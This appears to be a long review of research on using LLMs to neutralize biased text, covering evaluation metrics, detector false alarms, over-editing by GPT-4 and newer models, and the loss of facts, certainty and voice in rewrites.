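In October 2026, Jangra and de Wynter compared 32 measures with human ratings of texts rewritten in another writer's style. LLM judges correlated best with the human ratings on all four qualities tested. But correlations can be misleading when most ratings are the same, and they don't show how close a measure comes to human agreement. The researchers therefore trained a simple model to convert each measure's output to the human scale, then compared its predictions with always guessing the average rating and with the agreement among people.

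After this conversion, simple word and vector comparisons measured style at least as well as the best LLM judges. No measure worked well for every quality and language. Combining several measures helped most with style, roughly doubling the best single measure's score. This suggests that a simple measure can be useful if researchers first fit it to human ratings from the same task.

The same applies to an LLM judge's instructions. *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026) repeatedly adjusted the scoring guide for GPT-5-Chat until its decisions resembled human ratings of preserved information. Judges can also do well on news. In *NewsBench* (2026), one scored 0.79 out of 1 against expert labels of political lean. Using an LLM to predict readers' reactions is riskier, because *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) found that LLMs overestimated the effect of their own debiasing.

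### Catching both inaction and excess

The best combination is a set of checks that every rewrite must pass together:

1. **The specified bias is gone.** A judge, either a person or an LLM tested against people, compares the rewrite with a description of the problem.
2. **Nothing is missing.** Each factual statement in the source sentence is still there, with the same attribution and the same certainty, except where the bias lay in one of these.
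3. **Nothing is new.** The rewrite contains no fact, source or opinion that the source sentence lacked.
4. **Other wording is intact.** Edit precision covers unnecessary removals, and a count of added words covers the rest.

If each check $q_1$ to $q_4$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the score over $N$ sentences is

$$\text{joint success}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_{1i}\,q_{2i}\,q_{3i}\,q_{4i}$$

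Averaging the checks instead of multiplying them would rank doing nothing above both attempts at editing. The unchanged council sentence passes every check except the first, so it would score 75%. The version without "controversial" and "lengthy" would score 50%, because it removes the bias and adds nothing but loses information and changes wording that was fine. The version in which the council rejects the plan would score 25%. Joint success, which multiplies the checks, gives all three a 0 and only the reference edit a 1.

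The fourth check should allow some differences from the human editor's version, because a good rewrite may use different words. Two or more reference edits would help, as would asking raters whether each extra change was necessary. The test should also include sentences that need no editing, with their results reported separately. A system that copies everything would pass all of these and fail every biased sentence, so its combined score would depend on how many of each the test included.

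## Over-correction: changing more than the bias

Over-correction means changing wording that was not biased, or pushing a portrayal past neutral to the opposite slant, as PowerTransformer did when it reversed the gender gap in film scripts. LLMs usually over-correct by making needless changes. They misclassify neutral sentences as biased and edit them, or change more of a biased sentence than necessary.

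Ashkinaze and colleagues measured both problems on Wikipedia text. Their study came out at a conference in May 2026, but the models they tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium) date from early 2024 or earlier.

### False alarms on neutral sentences

Each model classified 300 sentences from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus as neutral or biased. Half were biased originals, and half were versions that human editors had neutralized. The researchers tried three definitions of neutrality, each with and without ten labeled examples from the same topic.

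GPT-3.5 averaged 55% accuracy, Mistral-Medium 59% and GPT-4 61%, all little better than guessing. The choice of definition made no significant difference. GPT-4 achieved the best result, 64%, with step-by-step reasoning and more examples, but this was not significantly better than its result with the best ordinary prompt.

GPT-3.5 tended to label sentences as biased and Mistral-Medium tended to label them as neutral, while GPT-4's errors were evenly split between the two. Giving GPT-3.5 ten examples reduced the share of sentences it labeled as biased from 83% to 59%. Across all models and prompts, 47% of the neutral sentences were wrongly labeled as biased.

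Two features of the test probably raised that figure. The main prompts all told the models to count even a slight violation as bias. And human editors often leave some bias behind, so a few of the "false" alarms may have been correct.

Others were plainly wrong. One sentence reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a "hypocrite", and GPT-4 objected that the word was an opinion stated as a fact. But the sentence attributes the opinion to the advertisement, as Wikipedia's policy requires.

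Mistral-Medium made the same mistake with a sentence saying that Iran's rulers had denounced the necktie as a decadent symbol of Western oppression. It treated the insult as Wikipedia's own opinion. GPT-3.5 flagged the word "zionist" in a description of Lehi, although Lehi was a Zionist paramilitary group.

### Detection by newer models

*Evaluating LLM-Based Bias Detection on Wikipedia* (Ahamed, Wang and Matthews, 2026) describes a similar test at Clarkson University of three Claude models, using 201 biased and 199 neutral sentences from the same corpus. The test used a short prompt that only asked whether a sentence was biased or neutral, and a long one that explained four principles of the neutrality policy. The shares below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

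| Model | Short prompt: bias caught | Short prompt: neutral text flagged | Long prompt: bias caught | Long prompt: neutral text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 61% | 45% | 89% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 17% | 69% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 4% | 68% | 30% |

Sonnet 4.5 with the long prompt had the best accuracy, 69%. With the short prompt, it labeled 378 of the 400 sentences neutral and scored 52%. Ahamed and colleagues credit the policy text for the improvement. But only the long prompt included the rule that even slight violations count as bias, so part of the gain could come from a stricter threshold rather than a better grasp of the policy.

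Adding examples to the long prompt didn't help Sonnet 4.5. Its accuracy fell to 67%, though the drop could be due to chance. Some of the examples were themselves over-corrections. One changed "proves that climate change is real" to "indicates climate change", which makes a well-established fact sound tentative. Wikipedia's policy warns against stating opinions as facts, but also against stating facts as opinions.

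Medical sentences had the highest error rate. Sonnet 4.5 disagreed with the human label on nine of the 14, with four false alarms and five misses. Fourteen sentences are too few for a firm conclusion, but models may mistake confident clinical language for overstatement. On 81 political sentences, where bias tends to be more explicit, the error rate was 27%.

A false-alarm rate of 30% is worse in practice than it looks in a balanced test, because most sentences in an ordinary article are presumably neutral. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sentences are biased. At its test rates, Sonnet 4.5 would flag 68 of those and about 270 neutral ones, so four out of five flagged sentences would need no edit. Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025, and later models may do better.

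### What GPT-4 changed in 200 sentences

A system can skip detection if a person has already found the biased sentence. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 rewrite 200 sentences that Wikipedia's editors had corrected, and compared its rewrites with the editors' corrections. GPT-4 either followed a plain instruction or used critique and revision, writing a paragraph on what was wrong with the sentence before rewriting it. The researchers ran each method with and without a request to change as few words as possible.

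Excluding very common words, GPT-4 added or removed an average of 13.88 words per sentence, compared with 3.79 for the human editors. The regression results break this down by prompt.

| Editor | Words added | Words removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique and revision, no added limit | 17.5 | 8.4 | 25.9 |
| Critique and revision, with limit | 6.8 | 6.1 | 12.9 |
| Plain instruction, no added limit | 5.1 | 5.4 | 10.5 |
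| Plain instruction, with limit | 2.8 | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4, average of the four | 8.0 | 5.8 | 13.9 |
| Human editors | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.8 |

Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that people neutralize text by removing words and GPT-4 by adding them, but for GPT-4 this is true only of the overall average, because of critique and revision. With a plain instruction, GPT-4 removed slightly more than it added, as the human editors did. Critique and revision gives the model a paragraph of complaints to answer, which may be why these rewrites grew so much. Without the limit, they averaged 47 words, compared with 28 for the human versions.

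The next table compares the words GPT-4 removed with the words the human editor removed. F1 combines edit precision and edit recall. "Overlap" is the number of words both removed divided by the number of words either removed. "Any match" is the share of sentences in which they removed at least one word in common.

| Prompt | Edit precision | Edit recall | F1 | Overlap | Any match | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
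| Critique and revision, no added limit | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Critique and revision, with limit | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Plain instruction, no added limit | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Plain instruction, with limit | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

Recall averaged 0.79 and precision 0.37 over the four prompts, so the human editor had kept nearly two-thirds of the words GPT-4 removed.

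Precision and recall moved in opposite directions throughout. Adding the limit to the plain instruction cut GPT-4's total changes by about 40% and raised precision from 0.37 to 0.47, though more than half of its removals still didn't match the human editor's. Recall fell from 0.77 to 0.67 because GPT-4 missed more of the words that had prompted the human edit.

This result is more discouraging because the plain instruction already asked for "minimal changes" in its opening sentence. The added limit mostly repeated a request that GPT-4 had not followed closely. The revision prompt had no such request until the researchers added the limit, which may explain why the limit halved the changes there.

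### Stylistic polish or better editing

Low precision doesn't prove that the extra edits made the sentences worse. The study's 147 US crowdworkers compared GPT-4's rewrites with the human editors' without knowing which was which. Both GPT-4 prompts in this experiment included the limit.

| GPT-4 prompt | GPT-4's rewrite more neutral | GPT-4's rewrite more fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 70% | 65% |
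| Critique and revision | 69% | 57% |

The crowdworkers had to pick one of the two, which could have exaggerated a weak preference. In a follow-up, the researchers let 20 people also answer "no substantial difference". People still preferred GPT-4's plain rewrite, choosing it 56% of the time, compared with 15% for the human version and 28% for "no substantial difference".

One explanation is that GPT-4 improved the style and the crowdworkers mistook good style for neutrality. GPT-4 did fix grammar and phrasing unrelated to bias. Two of the researchers checked 48 rewrites and found no invented facts, but 14 had unnecessary additions, mostly hedges and attempts at balance. In a sentence about which operating systems supported a feature, for example, GPT-4 added a warning that support can vary and that readers should check the documentation.

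Polish doesn't fully explain the ratings, though. The critique and revision prompt had a smaller lead in fluency than the plain instruction but almost the same lead in neutrality. If polish alone had swayed people, the lead in neutrality should have shrunk too. Crowdworkers who answered all three training questions correctly also preferred GPT-4's versions more strongly, at 75% for both prompts.

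The other explanation is that GPT-4 sometimes applied the policy better than the human editor. The best example is the herbal medicine clinic, where the human editor strengthened "can treat" to "treats". GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" after a critique and "provides services for" when given a plain instruction, and neither asserts that the treatments work.

Even here, people could disagree about the right wording. Ahamed and colleagues' prompt gives "claims to cure cancer" as an example of a violation and "is used to treat cancer" as the recommended wording, presumably because "claims" implies doubt. Some doubt is reasonable for a clinic offering unproven treatments. "Provides services for" avoids the problem but is vague about what the clinic does.

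In a sentence about a lawsuit over McDonald's coffee, the human editor deleted only "excellent", which described a newspaper article. GPT-4 also replaced "180-degree super-heated coffee" with "coffee heated to 180 degrees". This was an improvement because "super-heated" is a loaded way to describe coffee below the boiling point. But after a critique, GPT-4 also changed "about" to "approximately", which achieved nothing. Edit precision penalizes both changes equally.

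Ashkinaze and colleagues also praise GPT-4 for removing "gimmick" from a sentence about a wrestler. This example is less convincing, because in professional wrestling a gimmick is a performer's character. In the same rewrite, GPT-4 changed "awesome" freestyle raps to "engaging" ones, which is still a compliment.

Both explanations are therefore partly right, and a precision of 0.37 understates the quality of GPT-4's editing. It's unclear by how much, because the check of 48 rewrites looked for needless additions and removals but didn't count the extra edits that fixed real bias.

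### Why LLMs change too much

The false alarms suggest that LLMs rely heavily on strongly subjective words. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that the biased sentences models detected most easily contained words like "brilliant", while the ones they missed usually did not. One of the hard sentences says that people "can see far over the great plains of illinois" on a clear day. It's hard to see any bias in that, so the label may be wrong. But a model that relies on emotive words will also miss subtler bias, such as a verb that presupposes a disputed claim, and will flag emotive words in properly attributed opinions.

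The prompts also gave GPT-4 no option to leave a sentence unchanged. The plain instruction presented every sentence as biased and asked for a neutral version. The critique prompt asked for "specific ways" in which the sentence broke the policy, so GPT-4 had to find fault before rewriting it. This was fair in the experiment, where every sentence came from the biased half of the corpus, but the same prompts would encourage needless edits to ordinary text. Some tests also penalize light editing, such as the one in *Beyond Similarity*, which fails rewrites that are nearly unchanged.

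Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that training is a third cause, though they didn't test this. Developers train LLMs first to predict likely text and then to produce answers that people rate highly, and both stages favor smooth, conventional prose. A model trained this way may replace an awkward but neutral phrase because a smoother one is more probable.

Newer models can also change more than they are asked to. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Even when the prompt asked for minimal edits, the models increased the number of adjectives by 40% to 87% and cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. Students who revised their own essays typically changed the share of any word class by less than 5%.

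The models also received an expert's feedback on each essay, which may have called for larger changes, but the students had the same feedback. All three models made the essays more formal and impersonal. That would be a surprising coincidence if each had merely misunderstood the instruction, but it doesn't prove that training on human ratings is the cause.

### Using a detector as a gate

The simplest way to protect neutral text is to rewrite only the sentences that a detector flags, but how well this works depends on the detector. Using Sonnet 4.5 with the long policy prompt as the detector would leave 70% of neutral sentences untouched, but would also leave 32% of biased sentences uncorrected. The smaller UnBias-Plus model would be a poor detector, since Radwan and colleagues' scores suggest that it misjudged about half of the unbiased sentences in their test.

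*The "10th Juror"* shows how much a more elaborate detector can help. For each sentence of a Dutch government text, the system retrieves relevant law and guidance. Nine LLM reviewers then check the sentence for bias, each in one area such as disability or religion. The system adds a reviewer if the sentence concerns a group the nine don't cover. If the reviewers raise little concern, a fixed rule clears the sentence. Otherwise an LLM judge decides whether it needs a rewrite.

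| Detector | Neutral sentences flagged | F1 for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain instruction | 15.2% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12 worked examples | 9.6% | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all steps in one prompt | 6.7% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, full system | 2.5% | 0.88 |
| BERTje, a Dutch BERT model fine-tuned for the task | 3.1% | 0.81 |

The full system avoided most false alarms and still caught about 90% of the biased sentences. The fixed rule cleared 65% of sentences early, which lowered the cost from $18.30 to $7.35 per 1,000 sentences but did not make the system more accurate. The improvement in accuracy must therefore come from the retrieved guidance, the reviewers and the judge. A plain instruction cost $0.85 per 1,000 sentences.

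BERTje, a small fine-tuned model, is the more surprising result because it had almost as few false alarms as a system that makes about 12 LLM calls per sentence. But when the researchers replaced some of the biased terms with new expressions, BERTje's F1 fell to 0.55, while the full system's fell only to 0.85. A small detector might therefore be good enough for an office with stable vocabulary, if someone retrains it as the language changes.

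A gate does not limit the edits within a sentence that passes through it. In pilot runs of the Dutch system, broad rewrites often improved the tone but changed who had done what, so the researchers insisted on minimal edits. They also instructed the rewriting model to return nothing if it could find no safe rewrite, an option that GPT-4's prompts lacked.

### Teaching restraint

Developers could also train the editor itself to leave text alone by including unchanged sentences in its training data. MODULAR's main training data included none. The German gender-fair model was trained on such sentences, and it changed almost nothing in text that needed no edit. The method may work less well for neutralizing, because a loaded word is much harder to recognize than a missing gender star.

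Worked examples can have a similar effect without any training. *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts for GPT-4o mini on biased Wikipedia sentences. In English, BLEU against the reference edits rose from 0.34 with a simple instruction to 0.55 with a prompt that included a definition of the neutrality policy and five examples. The gains were 0.14 in Portuguese and 0.12 in Vietnamese.

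Judging by BLEU and a classifier trained to recognize neutral style, GPT-4o mini's rewrites came closer to what human editors do without becoming less neutral. The classifier rated 91% of the English rewrites as neutral, slightly more than before. This check was needed because BLEU rewards copying, so a higher score could also mean that the model had stopped fixing the bias. GPT-4, by contrast, lost recall when the prompt merely asked for fewer changes. Examples may work better than that instruction because they show how small a normal correction is, but the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of the policy definition.

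A program could also reject any rewrite that changes more than a fixed number of words, but that number would be hard to choose. The human editors in Ashkinaze and colleagues' sample changed 3.79 words on average, with a standard deviation of 4.01, so the right size of edit varies widely between sentences. A cap near the average would block many necessary corrections and still allow a two-word change that reverses the meaning. The cap would work better as a way to flag long edits for a person to review.

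### Leaving the decision to people

Human review can catch any kind of excess, but each extra change takes time to check. A reviewer would have to check about six changed words per sentence in GPT-4's plain rewrites with the limit, compared with about 26 for critique and revision without it. Ghosh and colleagues' news tool keeps this work manageable by rewriting only flagged sentences, and only when the user clicks a button. The user can switch between the two versions of the article and see the changes highlighted.

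Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest having people flag a biased passage, an LLM draft several neutral versions, and an editor choose one. English Wikipedia has since ruled this out for its articles. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* describes months of heated debate before volunteer editors accepted a new policy on March 20, 2026. The previous rule covered only articles written from scratch, Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. The new one also prohibits using LLMs to rewrite existing content.

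Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) explains that Wikipedia editors may still ask an LLM for basic copyedits to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the LLM adds no content of its own. This exception fits the evidence on over-correction fairly well, because writers are well placed to notice when a copyedit has changed their meaning.

Tone Check leaves the rewriting to people. In their test plan, Wikipedia's developers count a false alarm when someone declines to revise the text and marks the prompt as irrelevant, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. A related project, also described there, would highlight non-neutral sentences in published articles for newcomers to improve. With either tool, a false alarm changes nothing unless a person acts on it. But newcomers may be reluctant to overrule the software, and those who trust a false alarm will edit a sentence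 that was already neutral.

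## Loss of facts, emphasis and voice

An unneeded edit does little harm if it preserves the sentence's meaning, but often it doesn't. Even when a word needs changing, the edit can remove a fact, an attribution, justified emphasis or the writer's voice.

Some of the clearest examples come from journalists. In 2023 a team from Deutsche Welle, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation and Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism began building a tool to mark bias in English and Arabic news copy. They asked ChatGPT to neutralize sentences from news articles without changing the meaning. *BiasBlocker*, by Nguyen, Baris-Schlicht and colleagues, describes the rewrites.

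### Four kinds of loss

Three of the examples below are from that team. The senator example comes from *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025), which tested how AI tools answer a reporter's questions about a set of documents.

| Loss | Source | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| A fact changed | Legislators "swarmed by right-wing activists" who use deceit against the Equal Rights Amendment | Legislators "approached by activists from various perspectives" |
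| A true judgment weakened | "Anti-vaxxers" preparing to fight any new vaccine | "Individuals who have concerns about vaccines and their safety" |
| An attribution dropped | A senator's opinion, given at a hearing | An uncontested statement about the dangers of TikTok |
| A voice flattened | "the rest of us suckers who are covering our noses and mouths" | "those of us who wear masks to protect ourselves" |

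The activists in the source sentence are all right-wing. ChatGPT described them as having "various perspectives", a new claim that is false if the article was right. "Swarmed" and "hysteria" needed editing, but "right-wing" only identified the people. ChatGPT's prompt required it to keep the meaning, unlike PowerTransformer, which changes events by design.

"Anti-vaxxer" is unflattering, but the journalists thought it fit the people in the article, who would oppose any potential new vaccine. Someone with "concerns" might still get vaccinated. In another sentence, a wealth tax that "could end up eventually hurting middle-class families" became one that "may have potential consequences" for them. The original claim is debatable, but the rewrite removes it, since consequences can be good.

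The senator's case involved answering questions rather than rewriting, but the result was the same as when GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped "I believe" from a speaker's opinion. Editors can also invent an attribution. GPT-4 wrote that the herbal clinic "claims to treat" certain conditions, which was a sensible guess, but the source sentence hadn't mentioned any claim by the clinic.

Nguyen and colleagues count the sentence about masks among ChatGPT's successes because the edit removed the flowery language. That's fair for an encyclopedia entry. But "suckers" is sarcasm, and in an opinion column the sarcasm is part of the writer's meaning.

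### What two news editors found in 2024

The team turned its complaints into five criteria, and *Pitfalls of Conversational LLMs on News Debiasing* (Schlicht, Altiok and colleagues, 2024) used them to test four systems. All four are now out of date, but the test is still useful because working news editors did the grading.

The researchers drew 50 biased sentences at random from BABE, a collection of US news sentences labeled by media experts. They gave ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a short instruction to remove subjective language and discriminatory undertones without changing the meaning. The fourth system, T5, was fine-tuned on the Wiki Neutrality Corpus. Two editors divided the 200 rewrites between them, graded each from 1 to 3 on every criterion, and checked facts when in doubt. They reviewed each other's work and discussed disagreements. The table shows the share of rewrites that got the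 top grade.

| Criterion | T5 | Llama 2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text is unbiased | 34% | 86% | 84% | 62% |
| All facts still present | 78% | 16% | 38% | 24% |
| Meaning preserved | 82% | 26% | 32% | 26% |
| Grammar correct | 46% | 90% | 98% | 88% |
| Author's style preserved | 78% | 10% | 2% | 8% |

ChatGPT's 2% for style is one sentence out of 50. T5 shows nearly the reverse pattern, keeping the facts and style in most sentences but removing all the bias from only a third.

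Some of T5's lead must come from making fewer changes, since the editors judged 26% of its rewrites still highly biased. The checklist reserved the top style grade for rewrites that made all the necessary changes, but T5 got that grade 78% of the time and removed all the bias 34% of the time. In at least 44% of cases, then, the editors gave the top grade to a rewrite that still had some bias.

The published grades are separate for each criterion, so they give only a range for how often a system met two criteria at once. ChatGPT removed all the bias and kept all the facts in 22% to 38% of sentences. The upper limit is the smaller of its two scores, 84% and 38%, and the lower limit is the amount by which their sum exceeds 100%. For T5 the range is 12% to 34%. These ranges overlap, so the two systems may have done equally well on the combined test, but both passed it in fewer than half of the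 sentences.

The paper's main example is a sentence about Donald Trump giving states and local governments the right to reject refugees. In the original, most officials "blind-sided the administration by opting in" instead of saying no, according to two former officials. In GPT-4's version, most of them "have chosen to accept refugees". Schlicht and colleagues consider "blind-sided" biased because it conveys a strong negative opinion of what the officials did, but they also judge that the rewrite changed the facts and the context.

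The most obvious loss is the fact that the administration was surprised. "Blind-sided" conveys both surprise and criticism, and GPT-4 removed both. It also cut "instead of saying no", which set up the contrast. "Surprised the administration by opting in" would have kept the surprise and dropped most of the criticism.

Other edits softened wording that wasn't biased toward any group. GPT-4 turned the "ultimate power of force" that comes with carrying a gun into "a significant level of potential force". Llama 2 added facts, for example by changing "Wilkens" to "Judge Wilkens". The title was correct, and the model had probably memorized it in training. A reporter would still have to verify it, because a memorized title will be wrong if the person has since changed jobs.

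### LLM graders beside the editors

Schlicht and colleagues also had the three LLMs grade rewrites with the same checklist, then compared the LLMs' grades with the editors'. The table gives Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Criterion | Llama 2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text is unbiased | 0.07 | −0.05 | 0.11 |
| All facts still present | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
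| Meaning preserved | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Grammar correct | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Author's style preserved | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.04 |

The kappas of 0 for grammar may understate how well the LLMs agreed with the editors. If an LLM gives every rewrite a 3 and the editors give a 3 to 98% of them, the two agree 98% of the time, but chance agreement is also 98%, so kappa is 0. This doesn't explain the low agreement on whether rewrites kept the facts, because the editors' grades for that varied a lot. The LLMs tended to give the top grade, even though the editors often gave low ones.

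The grading prompt told the models not to explain their decisions, which may have made them worse. Belem and colleagues' more successful judge has to assess how certain each text sounds before comparing them. Judging neutrality still seems harder. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), versions of Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral rated texts from the two encyclopedias using a detailed definition of neutrality. All four gave the same rating to 34% of the Wikipedia texts and 14% of the Grokipedia texts. Their ratings were usually within a point of each other, but agreement beyond chance was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.42 and 0.38). A newsroom that replaced its editors with one of these models would get different decisions depending on the model.

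### Newer tests of certainty and facts

Radwan and colleagues also tested UnBias-Plus on sentences from BABE. GPT-4o Mini gave its two versions 4.09 and 4.18 out of 5 for keeping the meaning. These high scores may be inflated, because LLM graders were also generous about meaning in 2024.

Belem and colleagues tested whether rewriting changes how certain a claim sounds. They had five LLMs either paraphrase 397 scientific findings or rewrite them as if for *The New York Times*. The table gives the share of rewrites that changed the certainty.

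| Model | Paraphrase | News style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 43.1% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 64.0% | 69.3% |

The Claude, Gemini and Qwen models strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. When rewriting in news style, Claude and Gemini dropped hedges and used verbs like "discovered". "Discovered" is a factive verb, like "exposed", so these rewrites added the kind of bias that a neutralizing editor should remove.

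News writing encourages confident claims, but this only partly explains the changes in certainty. Journalists changed the certainty 23.9% of the time when writing about the same findings, although the comparison is rough because they had other information and goals. Larger models didn't fix the problem. In news style, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty 55.7% of the time, GPT-5.4 46.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 69.5%.

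Better instructions, which told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty, cut the average rate in news style from 64.3% to 41.9%. The instruction about certainty made the models strengthen claims about as often as they weakened them, so the changes roughly cancel out on average, but individual sentences still become more or less certain than the originals.

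Repeated rewriting can distort more sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 strengthened the claims in 20% of sentences from radiology reports after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Critique and revision also rewrites a text several times, so it could have the same problem unless every version is compared with the original sentence.

Other kinds of rewriting also lose facts. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) compared 91,953 rewritten scientific abstracts with their originals. The rewrites had similar sentence vectors to the originals, but some numbers and capitalized terms were missing, and the amount lost depended on the model. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026), rewritten articles kept only 52% of the named people, places and organizations, though they were also 40% shorter. Nine of the ten articles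 the researchers checked by hand still had the key facts, so a missing name isn't always an important loss.

Distinctive writing may lose more facts when rewritten. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) had LLMs restate medical cases told in different voices. The rewrites kept 96% of the facts from the plainest version, but 84% and 81% from two versions in more distinctive patient voices. The models also added details expected in a medical case. About 12% of the invented values matched the original exam question behind the case, which suggests that the models were recalling it, much as Llama 2 had recalled the judge.

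### Losing the writer's voice

van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 personal stories. He measured 13 features of style, and all three models moved all 13 in the same direction. On average, they cut contractions by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, and increased commas by 67%. One writer's "I'm absolutely broken" became "I am absolutely broken", which sounds oddly composed for someone who can't stop crying.

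The models also cut words like "because" and added phrases such as "looking back". These edits make a person describing events as they happened sound like someone who has already made sense of them. The change is easy to miss because no single fact is wrong.

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone reduced the changes by only 32%. It limited added emotional words and longer vocabulary fairly well, but did little to keep first-person pronouns. It sometimes overcorrected, with GPT-5.4 and Claude using slightly more contractions than the original writers.

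A light edit can change an argument too. In one of the student essays that Abdulhai and colleagues tested, the writer argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku was told to fix only the grammar, but it changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready, which the new reason contradicts.

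Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write essays on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o Mini. The share of essays that took no side was about 69% higher among heavy users than among people without the LLM. Participants chose how much to use it, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with. But if the LLM caused the difference, it removed opinions without being asked to.

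### Can bias come out with the meaning intact?

The case for neutralizing assumes that a writer could state the same facts without the slant. One of the definitions that Wessel and colleagues gave their raters makes this assumption explicit by contrasting "Police crushed a mob after midnight" with "Police dispersed the crowd after midnight" as two descriptions of the same facts.

"Dispersed" is accurate if officers told people to go home and they went. If officers beat them, it leaves out the most important fact. Another pair in the same set changes "Agitators swarmed the courthouse steps" to "Protesters gathered outside the courthouse", which also omits that the people were on the steps.

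The assumption works well for words that only express the writer's feelings. Removing "fantastic" from a description of some reproductions loses an opinion but no facts. But the praise was part of what the sentence told the reader, so "meaning intact" can only mean that the facts are intact. Pryzant and colleagues' goal of staying as close as possible to the original meaning is more realistic.

Many loaded words mix opinion with fact. A Wikipedia editor removed a condemnation by changing a man's "exploitation of leased labor" to his "use" of it. But exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, and whether that happened depends on facts such as pay, coercion and the workers' freedom to leave. If the man forced prisoners to work unpaid in dangerous conditions, "exploitation" is accurate, and "use" is too vague to distinguish what he did from ordinary employment.

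Even an everyday substitution can lose a fact. The Register (2022) reported that Google Docs had suggested replacing "landlord" with "property owner". A property owner, unlike a landlord, may have no tenants.

A milder word can also be biased. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists euphemism as a form of manipulation because soft words for harsh acts favor whoever committed them. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) similarly argues that its own field's term "algorithmic bias" makes unfair results sound accidental and hides the responsibility of the people who built the system, whereas "algorithmic oppression" points to the institutions behind those results. Many readers will find "oppression" too strong, but the choice between the terms is partly a disagreement about who is responsible, which using the milder term doesn't settle.

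Avoiding a subject can have the same effect. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) cites an analysis of corporate statements about racial injustice in which companies were reluctant even to use the word "race". Kuo and colleagues' ban on mentioning race alongside negative actions would similarly discourage mentioning race in a crime report.

The hardest cases involve presuppositions. Imagine that two newspapers print the same headline about a politician "exposed" as a fraud, one after a conviction and the other on a rival's word. The first headline should stay as it is, and the second needs a verb like "described", but an editor that sees only the wording can't tell them apart. If a share $q$ of otherwise identical headlines rest on unproven claims, then the best accuracy it can reach is

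$$\max(q,\,1-q)$$

When $q$ is 0.7, the editor should always change the verb, which will be wrong 30% of the time. More paired examples can improve its estimate of $q$, but they can't help it determine which headline it is editing.

An LLM has some advantage here, because its training data may include the politician's conviction. But the data won't include this morning's verdict, and GPT-3.5's false alarm about Lehi suggests that an LLM doesn't always use the facts it was trained on.

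The same problem arises in medicine. In announcing UnBias-Plus, the Vector Institute (2026) suggests the tool might change "noncompliant patient refused medication" to "patient declined medication". That's a clear improvement if the patient turned down one pill after asking about side effects. But if the patient has missed treatment for months, the next doctor needs to know, and the record should give the dates of the missed treatment instead of either wording. The tool can't supply those dates, and the institute says the tool doesn't verify factual accuracy.

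### What could protect the meaning

One answer is to edit only wording that the evidence doesn't support. An editor would keep "murdered" after a conviction but change it to "killed" before one. *Beyond Similarity* uses a cautious version of this, prompting its model to leave a sentence unchanged when an edit would need outside information. This prevents bad guesses but leaves unfounded accusations in place, and someone still has to find the evidence.

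Attribution is often better than a milder word. Under the Wikipedia policy quoted in *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025), editors should attribute opinions to particular sources or, where justified, describe them as widely held. "Historians have described this as exploitation" keeps the strong word and shows who used it. But a learned editor given only one sentence can't check whether any historian did. It can invent a source or use phrases like "is seen as", which Hagar and colleagues criticize for not identifying who holds the view. Attribution can also make an established fact sound like one side's opinion.

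Fact-checking a rewrite against its source sentence is easier than fact-checking the source sentence against the world. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) used an LLM to audit consumer complaints that another model had rewritten in a different style. The auditor lists every change in amounts, dates, the order of events, who was responsible, whether something happened, how certain a claim is and what the writer wants. It then decides whether any of these could change how a company should respond.

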